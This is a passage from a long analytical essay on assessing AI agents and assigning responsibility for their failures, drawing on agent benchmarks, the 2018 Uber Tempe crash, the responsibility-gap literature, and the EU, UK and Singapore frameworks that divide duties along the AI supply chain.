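More recently, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents follow a procedure separately from how well they respect prohibitions. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, they tested 17 models on 500 scenarios based on workflows from real support calls. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 4.7 out of 5 for respecting its guardrails, 3.7 for using tools correctly and 3.5 for following the workflow. A company with such an agent would probably gain more from helping it through the required steps than from adding prohibitions.

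An agent might not need a better model to follow policy more closely. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), which covers 703 customer-support conversations, a more structured way of directing the agent let GPT-4o-mini follow policy better than the more capable GPT-4o. A policy score therefore measures the model and its surrounding software together.

Averages can also hide inconsistency, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats as a separate dimension from robustness, predictability and safety. In Cao and colleagues' shop tests, Kimi reached the correct result in 61 per cent of runs but succeeded in all four attempts on only 31 per cent of tasks.

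### Assessing the project as well as the agent

All these tests begin after somebody has built an agent. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University offer outside assessors a framework that starts with the decision to build one. They divide the project into stages, from its purpose through data, modelling and testing to deployment and monitoring.

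The framework has four components: a matrix of responsibilities, interview questions for each role, a maturity matrix and a template for the final report. The maturity matrix has four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". It grades process and outcome separately, since a team may carefully study how a tool would fit into people's work and still produce one that fits badly.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems. The first had tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already retired it. The second, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. They also presented the framework to two experts from large financial companies, who expected professionals to find it easy to learn.

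The interviews revealed problems that no test of a tagging model could have found. One employee said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". Another said the project came from the company's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI. A user of the housing tool wanted concrete information about its effects on people but had no way to get it. The same user struggled with some of the assessors' questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

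The trial tested the process half of the framework better than the outcome half. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they could not compare what people said with what the systems did. They also did not return later to see whether their recommendations had improved anything. They acknowledge both limits and note that outsiders often have trouble getting such records.

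### Whether fairness belongs to a stage

One objection to judging trustworthiness by stages comes from the housing tool. Whether the tool treats single parents fairly depends on the pattern of its recommendations across many families, and no stage of a single run contains that pattern.

The refund agent could have the same problem even if every stage worked perfectly. Suppose the policy requires a clear photograph of a broken item. A thousand customers with new phones and a thousand with old phones make valid claims, but 4 per cent of the photographs from new phones and 20 per cent of those from old phones are too blurred to use. The agent correctly identifies the blurred photographs and applies the policy, so it refuses 40 valid claims from customers with new phones and 200 from customers with old phones.

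An assessor would discover this only by comparing outcomes between groups, so the objection is right about where to look. Al-Refai and colleagues also judge fairness by whether an agent's actions lead to fair outcomes for different groups. The stages still help in choosing a remedy. The shop could help customers take better photographs or accept other proof of damage, but a more accurate photograph classifier would change nothing.

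Some unfairness occurs within the process. Cao and colleagues warn that agents may demand more verification from some groups than from others. For example, customers with foreign names might have to prove their identity twice but still all get their refunds, so refund rates would look equal. The difference would appear in the number of messages each group has to send, which Cao and colleagues already count as a measure of the burden on users.

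Societal and environmental wellbeing fits the stages least well. If the agent replaces half of the shop's support staff, the effect on them comes from the decision to deploy it, no matter how well it reads requests or calls tools.

### Better scores for the same system

A second objection is that an organisation can raise its scores without changing the system. Laskar and colleagues had five language models judge the same conversations. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8 per cent of scenarios according to the strictest judge and 58.6 per cent according to the most lenient. An organisation could gain almost 25 percentage points by switching from the strictest judge to the most lenient, and without human judgements for comparison, nobody can tell which judge was most accurate. It could also report only the automated rule checks, such as whether the agent had called every required tool. GPT-5.4 passed these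 90.6 per cent of the time.

Formulas offer similar opportunities. One metric in Al-Refai and colleagues' survey, tool utilisation efficacy, is a weighted sum:

TUE = α × (tool selection accuracy) + β × (tool usage efficiency) + γ × (call precision)

The evaluator chooses the weights. Suppose the refund agent scores 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 on the three parts, with the last score low because it often enters the wrong amount. With equal weights, its TUE is 0.88. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its TUE is 0.945, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9, even though the agent enters just as many wrong amounts.

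Questionnaires are even easier to fill in favourably. The Expert Group's guidelines include an assessment list, mainly for developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) criticise reliance on manual questionnaires, including the 2020 version of this list, because assessors rarely connect the answers to logs and other operating evidence. They want organisations to show that each control is adequate for the risk and effective in use. For a payment limit, organisations would show that the amount is low enough and that the software has stopped larger payments.

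The problem partly applies to Lupo and colleagues' own work too. They compared thirteen assurance frameworks using a benchmark they had designed, and found a general lack of automation and continuous monitoring. They then used the same benchmark to rate their own framework "posture-ready".

An assessor can make scores harder to manipulate by fixing the judge, the weights and the thresholds before testing, and by hiding the test cases from the developers. She can also test the score by breaking part of the system on purpose. For example, she could switch off the return tool's delivery check in a copy of the shop's system. If the policy score stays the same, either another safeguard stopped the bad refunds or the test never included an undelivered order.

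## From a failed stage to a responsible party

An assessor who finds that the return tool paid for an undelivered order knows what to repair. She may also think she knows who should answer for the loss. Her reasoning would go like this:

1. The harm began at a particular stage of the loop.
2. Some party controlled that stage.
3. That party could have foreseen and prevented the failure.
4. Therefore, that party is responsible.

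Any of the premises can be false, and "responsible" in the conclusion has several meanings.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses, adapting a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

- **Causal responsibility** means being a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the main one. The test they suggest is whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm.
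- **Role-responsibility** consists of the tasks, moral duties and legal duties attached to a role. A role should be clear, appropriate to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties.
- **Legal liability** means being subject to punishment or having to pay compensation. Crimes generally require a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty.
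- **Moral responsibility** for a harm requires that someone caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

On this account, an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but it cannot have duties, be liable or deserve blame, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

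Under vicarious liability, a company can be liable for a wrong that somebody else committed. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) describes a case in which a woman was struck and killed after her Uber driver pulled over along a California highway. The arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that it was only a technology platform and awarded the woman's parents $40 million. Someone looking for the failed stage in perception, reasoning or action would have found the driver, who was human, but missed the company's liability.

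### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The table simplifies the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

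| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately vehicle and unknown object | Assumed she was stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary, then that she was travelling along the next lane |
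| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. It expected the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritise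 one system's commands over the other's.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. Investigators found that her personal phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

### Did the harm begin at one stage?

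The sensors detected Herzberg in time, so the collision looks like a failure of understanding. In a simulation by Uber, later software classified her correctly and avoided the crash by braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

But changes elsewhere could have saved her too. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of her movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

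Under Porter and colleagues' test, the software's errors, the disabled braking and the operator's inattention were all causes. Together with Herzberg's presence in the road, they were sufficient for the collision, which probably would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Asking where the harm "began" puts the causes in order but does not show which mattered most. The order also depends on how far back the assessor looks, since Uber made some of its decisions months before the drive.

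A rough calculation from the Board's figures suggests that the one-second delay made little difference by itself, and that the software's limits on braking mattered more. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase the deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second. If it had started braking immediately within those limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. If it had braked as hard as the road allowed, after a lag of 0.3 seconds, the impact speed would have been about 20 mph.

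The Tempe car recorded its classifications several times a second. But for language-model agents, even experts with complete logs are often unsure which step caused a failure.

### Did anyone control it?

Uber's design left emergency decisions to Vasquez. She could brake or steer at any time, so in one sense she controlled that stage.

Uber controlled her working conditions. In autumn 2017, it cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to test more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber's cars had cameras pointed at their operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. The few checks supervisors made had still caught 18 operators using phones in less than a year.

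The operator's role also fell short of Porter and colleagues' criteria. People are poor at watching automation that seldom fails, so the role may not have been achievable for a whole shift. Its duties also conflicted, because the operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

Neither problem fully excuses Vasquez. She had not used the tablet for 19 minutes, and both sides said she was looking at a phone, which company policy prohibited. She controlled her own attention, and Uber controlled whether anything would protect a pedestrian if it lapsed. Two parties therefore fit the premise that "some party" controlled the stage.

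### Could they have foreseen and prevented it?

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang et al., 2025) describes two standards for attributing responsibility. The first, based on intention and culpability, requires that a party chose freely and actually knew the particular facts. By that standard, nobody was responsible for Herzberg's death, because nobody at Uber knew she would be there and Vasquez had not seen her. The second, based on risk and negligence, requires that a party caused the harm and that the consequence was reasonably foreseeable.

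The assessor's third premise uses the negligence standard, and Uber seems to meet it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included scenarios with such pedestrians. Yet the software was not designed to expect them. Uber only had to foresee that somebody might cross there and that the software might make a mistake, not that it would classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn.

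However, a party that could have prevented a harm is to blame only if it also failed to take reasonable care, so the argument needs that further premise. Uber could have made a fatal collision very unlikely by testing at walking pace, and so could every other company. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited itself to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Whether it should have been that cautious earlier depends on what reasonable care required.

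### What the Board and the prosecutors concluded

The Board found that the "probable cause" was that Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency, all because of a poor safety culture. Uber had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona transport department didn't oversee testing sufficiently.

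In naming a probable cause, the Board does not assign fault or liability, and US law prohibits using its reports as evidence in civil actions for damages. The contributing factors also involve Arizona's regulators, who controlled no part of the car's loop, so a search confined to its stages would miss them.

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so the case went to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its report, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her decision does not contradict the Board's findings, since a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime. But she gave no reasons in her letter, so it is unclear which element of a crime was missing.

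Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that, with a single employee in the car, a crash was inevitable. These arguments are compatible, since Vasquez could deserve blame for looking at a phone, and Uber for an arrangement in which one distracted employee was enough to get somebody killed.

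Porter and colleagues cite the case as an example of a "liability sink", in which the nearest human operator bears liability for failures that many others contributed to. They call the moral equivalent a "moral crumple zone". They agree that Vasquez was negligent, but object to her alone being held criminally liable. Their explanation, that the nearest operator is often the easiest party to sue, does not fit the civil side of the case, in which Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). An assessor who asks only who was "held responsible" would get two answers, because the operator was punished criminally while the company settled the family's claim.

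### When nobody seems responsible

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns from experience, it may act on rules that nobody wrote, and neither its maker nor its operator may have enough control to be blamed fairly. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

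The problem of many hands, by contrast, arises when so many people contributed to a harm that nobody can fairly divide the responsibility among them. In Tempe, engineers set the braking limits, managers removed the second operator, and supervisors did not watch the videos. Each group could say that the car would have been safe if the others had done their jobs better.

In *Mind the Gaps* (2020), Burton, McDermid, Porter and colleagues distinguished three gaps. A semantic gap exists when the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do are missing, a responsibility gap when those for holding people morally responsible are missing, and a liability gap when those for compensating victims are missing. One gap does not have to lead to another. For example, Uber's specification left out people crossing away from crosswalks, but some people could still have foreseen the danger,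 and there was a company to settle with the victim's family.

The Tempe crash is a weak example of Matthias's responsibility gap because the system's designers chose to discard an object's history after reclassification, limit braking and disable the Volvo system. A better example would be a language model that issues a refund because of an odd phrase nobody could have expected to matter.

Even then, people chose to use the model and set the conditions for its use. The shop can predict that some message will mislead its agent, even if it cannot predict which one. It decides whether refunds need approval, how large they can be and which records the agent can reach. In the Uber case, the NTSB similarly reasoned that an experimental system was expected to fail, so the danger depended on the safeguards around it. This is a strong reply to Matthias because somebody controlled the decision to rely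 on the machine, even though nobody controlled the machine's own decision.

The reply does not close every gap. Suppose the shop tests its agent thoroughly and restricts its access, but the agent reveals a customer's address through a flaw that no specialist knew about. The shop knowingly took a risk, but the risk may have been reasonable, and it would be unfair to blame the shop as if it had been careless. Porter and colleagues argue that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can disappear. But sometimes nobody is to blame for an ordinary accident either, and they do not show that somebody must be to blame for every harm.

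The customer may still deserve an explanation and compensation. Under strict product liability, a person harmed by a defective product can receive compensation without proving negligence. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) recognises forms of moral responsibility that come from social norms and do not always require causation. Under such norms, a society could expect deployers to answer for their systems even when they had taken every reasonable precaution.

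The problem of many hands is easier to deal with in law than in ethics. A court can order a company to pay without deciding which employee was most at fault. Porter and colleagues also treat institutions as moral agents, but they hold that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. On that view, blaming Uber is a reasonable start, but someone still has to work out what its engineers, managers and supervisors each did.

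Practical reasons may also determine which party the law holds responsible. Porter and colleagues imagine a crewless ship that loses contact with its remote operator in heavy rain. Salt covers its cameras, its software fails to classify another vessel in time, and several sailors die in the collision. The operator could not have steered the ship, but might deserve some blame for failing to warn the other crew. The sailors' families might sue over the cameras because poor maintenance is much easier to prove than a fault in the collision-avoidance software. They could win even if the software had contributed more to the deaths.

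## How organisations assign duties

Poor maintenance of a ship's cameras is easier to prove if someone has written down whose job it was to clean them. Companies, standards bodies and legislators assign many such duties in advance. They mostly divide them by position in the supply chain, team within a company or stage of the system's life cycle. They rarely divide them by stage of the loop, which would make one party responsible for sensing and another for deciding.

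### Roles in the supply chain

ISO/IEC's standard on AI terminology covers all of these subjects, but in separate clauses. One describes how systems get from predictions through decisions to actions, another follows a system from inception to retirement, and a third defines the roles of the people and organisations involved:

- An AI **producer** designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI.
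- An AI **provider** offers such products or services, or a platform for building them.
- An AI **customer** uses them or makes them available to users.
- An AI **partner** supplies related services, such as data, integration or auditing.
- An AI **subject** is a person or organisation that the system affects.

A sixth role covers policymakers and regulators. One organisation can have several roles. For example, a shop that buys a language model and builds a refund agent with it is both a customer of the model's developer and the producer of the agent. The woman returning a water bottle is an AI subject, although the shop would call her a customer.

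The EU's AI Act assigns legal duties to two main roles, provider and deployer, and the shop is both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

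The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes sifting job applications but not handling refunds. If the shop used the same language model to build an agent that sifts CVs, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. The system would still be high-risk if an employee reviewed the agent's choices. The shop would have to manage the system's risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

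If the shop bought a finished CV-sifting system instead, it would normally be only a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It would also have to suspend the system if it had reason to think that using it as instructed could present a risk. One duty does correspond to a stage of the loop, since a deployer must ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them.

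These high-risk duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the EU published in July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Guidelines on duties along the supply chain were still being prepared in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE).

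Singapore's framework for agents, which is guidance, not law, divides duties among more roles. Version 1.5, from May 2026, separates companies that provide platforms for agents from those that build agents on them. The table compares the three sets of roles.

| Party | ISO/IEC | AI Act | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the language model | Producer and provider | Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer |
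| Company that hosts the software for building agents | Provider | Supplier, if the finished system is high-risk | Platform provider |
| Company whose service the agent calls as a tool | Depends on the service | Supplier, if the finished system is high-risk | Tooling provider |
| Shop, when it builds the agent | Producer | Provider | System provider |
| Shop, when it uses the agent | Customer | Deployer | Deployer |
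| Consultancy that tests the agent | Partner | No general role | Not in the chain |
| Woman returning the bottle | Subject | Person affected, without duties | End user |

IMDA holds that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do, even when much of the technology comes from outside the organisation. It advises them to specify in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the contracts leave gaps.

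Because a contract can't reveal everything about an opaque product, IMDA suggests that deployers ask suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data, and to offer technical controls such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of its tool calls. If a supplier refuses, the deployer can choose another, build its own agent or withhold sensitive data. The drug company MSD limits access more broadly. By default, it confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own products, because the vendor may not have tested them elsewhere.

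### Dividing duties inside a company

IMDA gives an example of an organisation that divides duties among four groups. Leaders set goals, permitted uses and limits on data access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the usage policies, attend training and report problems.

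These groups match departments that most large companies already have, so the division is easy to adopt. It is less clear for decisions that involve more than one group. For example, a rule that refunds above $100 need approval is partly a limit on permitted use, which the leaders set, and partly a design requirement, which the product team sets. Each group could assume that the other had chosen the $100 limit based on the shop's losses.

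PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, uses three coordinated agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. They work mostly in sequence, with loops for retrieving more information or restructuring the draft. According to IMDA, four groups share the duties:

- The use case owner confirms that the application serves a legitimate need, and is accountable for its responsible use and for arranging human oversight.
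- The technology risk team helps to assess risks and advises on controls, including access to data.
- The AI Factory, an internal development unit, builds and maintains the application, monitors it for model changes and manages updates.
- End users and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

None of these groups corresponds to a single agent or stage, so a user who finds a false figure can report it to the AI Factory without first working out which agent introduced it.

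The arrangement still relies heavily on the specialists who review the drafts. If the agents fail to retrieve the one document that contradicts a draft, a specialist who checks every sentence against the documents they did retrieve will find no error. To check that nothing is missing, she has to search for herself. PwC's account shows that a company can divide the work this way, but it gives no figures on how often reviewers find mistakes and no other evidence of how well the division works.

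### One party for the driving

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes one party responsible for a driverless vehicle's whole perception-reasoning-action loop. Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for the way the vehicle drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to a briefing by the law firm CMS, also titled *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. If a supplier's camera misses a cyclist or a map mislabels a lane, regulators can approach the entity without first identifying which stage failed. The entity can take up the fault with its supplier.

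The Act also creates two roles for overseeing or using the vehicle. Some self-driving features need a "user-in-charge", who sits where she could control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Under section 47, she commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, subject to exceptions. For other purposes the law treats her as the driver, so she could still be responsible for things such as insurance. Other features do not need anyone in the vehicle who could take control. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee those journeys, and the same company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity.

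This division would protect some people from becoming the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues describe. It would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, because the immunity covers only authorised vehicles with the relevant feature switched on, and she was supervising an experimental car. Test drivers who look at a phone could still be held liable.

The division also depends on a clear boundary between the vehicle's job and the person's. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that ministers must specify how someone switches each feature on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle can drive itself. Difficulties arise at the limits of those circumstances, when the vehicle asks the user-in-charge to take over. The government requested evidence on these "transition demands", among other subjects, in the Department for Transport's consultation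 *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, which closed in March 2026. The government had published no response by late July.

Much of the Act is not yet in operation. Ministers cannot authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and consultation on the draft ended on 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. A permit scheme for driverless passenger services began on 15 May 2026, and restrictions on marketing a vehicle as "self-driving" start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

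The permits also divide power between public bodies. In London, the national government grants them, but only with the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that, by October 2026, Transport for London had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent but had given no publication date. The Assembly also heard that dealings between driverless vehicles and emergency services were disjointed. Even when one party is responsible for the driving, a fire crew may not know whom to call if a vehicle blocks the road.

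### A table for the refund agent

The shop could similarly take responsibility to its customers for the whole refund, whichever supplier or team made a mistake, but it would still need to know who does each job. The table below assigns the work in the refund traced earlier, from the customer's message to the saved note. It is for a shop that built the agent with a purchased model, runs it on a cloud platform and sends money through a payment company.

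| Stage | Who supplies it | Who tests it | Who may stop it | What record proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing: messages and order records reach the model | Cloud platform; IT team for the database tools | IT team | Security lead, by revoking a tool's access | Log of every message and tool reply |
| Understanding: the model works out what the customer wants | Model developer; product team for the instructions | Product team, with simulated customers | Support manager, by sending conversations to staff | Form completed by the model, with the model version |
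| Deciding: the model proposes a refund | Model developer; head of support for the policy | Product team, against a loss limit set by finance | Employee who approves refunds | Her name, her decision, the time and the evidence she opened |
| Acting: the tool records the return and the money goes out | IT team; payment company | IT team, on a copy of the database | Finance manager, by pausing payments | Database change matched to the payment company's receipt |
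| Acting: the agent saves a note for later | Model developer; cloud platform for storage | Product team | Support manager, by deleting the note | The note, its date and the conversation it came from |

A job title is only part of assigning oversight duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence that names the reviewer and shows their authority to decide, what triggers their intervention, where they escalate problems and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

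The shop can also calculate how quickly someone must be able to stop a stage. At 10,000 refunds a month and $50 each, the agent pays out about $700 an hour. If a fault in the return tool made it pay every refund twice, the shop would lose $500, its whole monthly allowance for mistakes, in about 43 minutes. A finance manager with the authority to pause payments can't do so while asleep, so the shop needs a deputy on duty or an automatic limit on hourly payments.

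Software can enforce some of these assignments. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may access and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that it does not allow and records the attempt. The record links the limit to the director who approved it, although the hardware cannot check whether the maximum is sensible.

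The records also have to distinguish people from agents. If the refund agent logs in with an employee's account, the database will show that the employee paid the agent's refunds. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and recording whether it acted independently or on someone's behalf.

### What the tables achieve

Filling in a table can expose work that nobody does. The shop may have a tester for every stage except the saved notes, or a log that nobody reads regularly. Uber had a similar gap in Tempe, where supervisors rarely reviewed the video of its operators. If a table had included a column for records, somebody would have had to produce evidence of those reviews, though managers could still have ignored a blank entry.

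There is little evidence that such tables prevent harm. The company cases in IMDA's framework describe arrangements without measuring their effect on errors. Kim and colleagues' assurance framework includes a responsibility matrix, but their trial gives more support for using the framework to find gaps than for claiming that it makes systems safer.

A table by stage can also hide shared components. The same model runs in three of the five rows above, and the product team's instructions guide it in all three, although the table lists them only under understanding. If the team changes the instructions so that the agent responds more generously when customers change their minds, the agent may pass the understanding tests more often but also start proposing refunds that the policy forbids. If different people own the two rows, each may see only half of the effect. One person should therefore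 own the model and its instructions across all the rows and be responsible for repeating every affected test after a change.

IMDA recommends matching the review to the risk of the change. It suggests that minor changes may need only a lighter process, material changes a full review, and critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions an immediate new risk assessment. It gives refining a prompt as an example of a minor change, but some prompt edits are risky. For instance, deleting the words "only if the shop has delivered the order" from the agent's instructions is a small edit that could be expensive.

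### When the model changes without notice

A change review cannot begin until somebody knows about the change. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a supplier may know of updates or emerging risks that the company using its product does not. If a developer replaces a model but keeps its name, every entry in the shop's table will still look correct, but the test results will describe the old model.

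The shop could ask its supplier for a model version that stays fixed and for advance notice of changes. It could also run its own checks, such as repeating 300 simulated conversations every night. Suppose the current model breaks the policy in 1 per cent of them and a new version does so in 3 per cent, so the expected number of violations rises from three a night to nine. If the shop investigates whenever it sees eight or more, and violations are independent, it will have a false alarm about once every three months and will notice the new version on about two nights in three.

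The same check would be unlikely to reveal an increase in rarer errors. If the violation rate rose from one in 1,000 conversations to three in 1,000, the nightly run would usually show no violations or one at either rate. For those errors, the shop has to rely on notice from the supplier or on safeguards that work with any model, such as the return tool's own check of the order.

### Duties without access

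Some parties lack the information they need to perform their duties, a problem the AI Act addresses for high-risk systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one can require the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A shop that ignored such a restriction and built a CV-sifting agent would have a provider's obligations without this right to the original provider's help.

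The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, except for most free and open-source parts. Schnurr argues that this becomes impractical in long supply chains, because a provider cannot make an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. He proposes that each company share information with its direct business partners, who would obtain what they need from their own suppliers.

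Schnurr's proposal would make the exchanges manageable, but information could get lost at every link. He also wants to limit this duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. That would protect a small web service from demands it could not have expected, but it would leave the provider with no claim on some suppliers whose products affect its system. The paper's series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how far suppliers' duties extend, although Schnurr alone is responsible for his conclusions.

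Under Article 26, a deployer must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only to the extent that it controls them. This limit is fair because a deployer can't keep logs that only another company holds. But if the hosting company deletes the logs after 30 days, the deployer may have met its legal duty and still be unable to show what happened. The deployer therefore needs a contract that gives it copies of the logs, preferably signed before an incident occurs.

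Agents make the problem harder because they can connect to outside services while running. Suppose the refund agent checks a courier's public tracking page and pays once a parcel is marked "delivered". The courier then starts using the word for parcels that have reached a local depot. It has no contract with the shop about the agent and may not know the agent exists, so it has no reason to warn the shop. The table can name an employee to test the tracking tool, but she cannot require the courier to tell her when it changes what "delivered" means. The shop could instead withhold each refund until its own warehouse staff have scanned the returned item, which would give the duty to people who can see whether the bottle is there.
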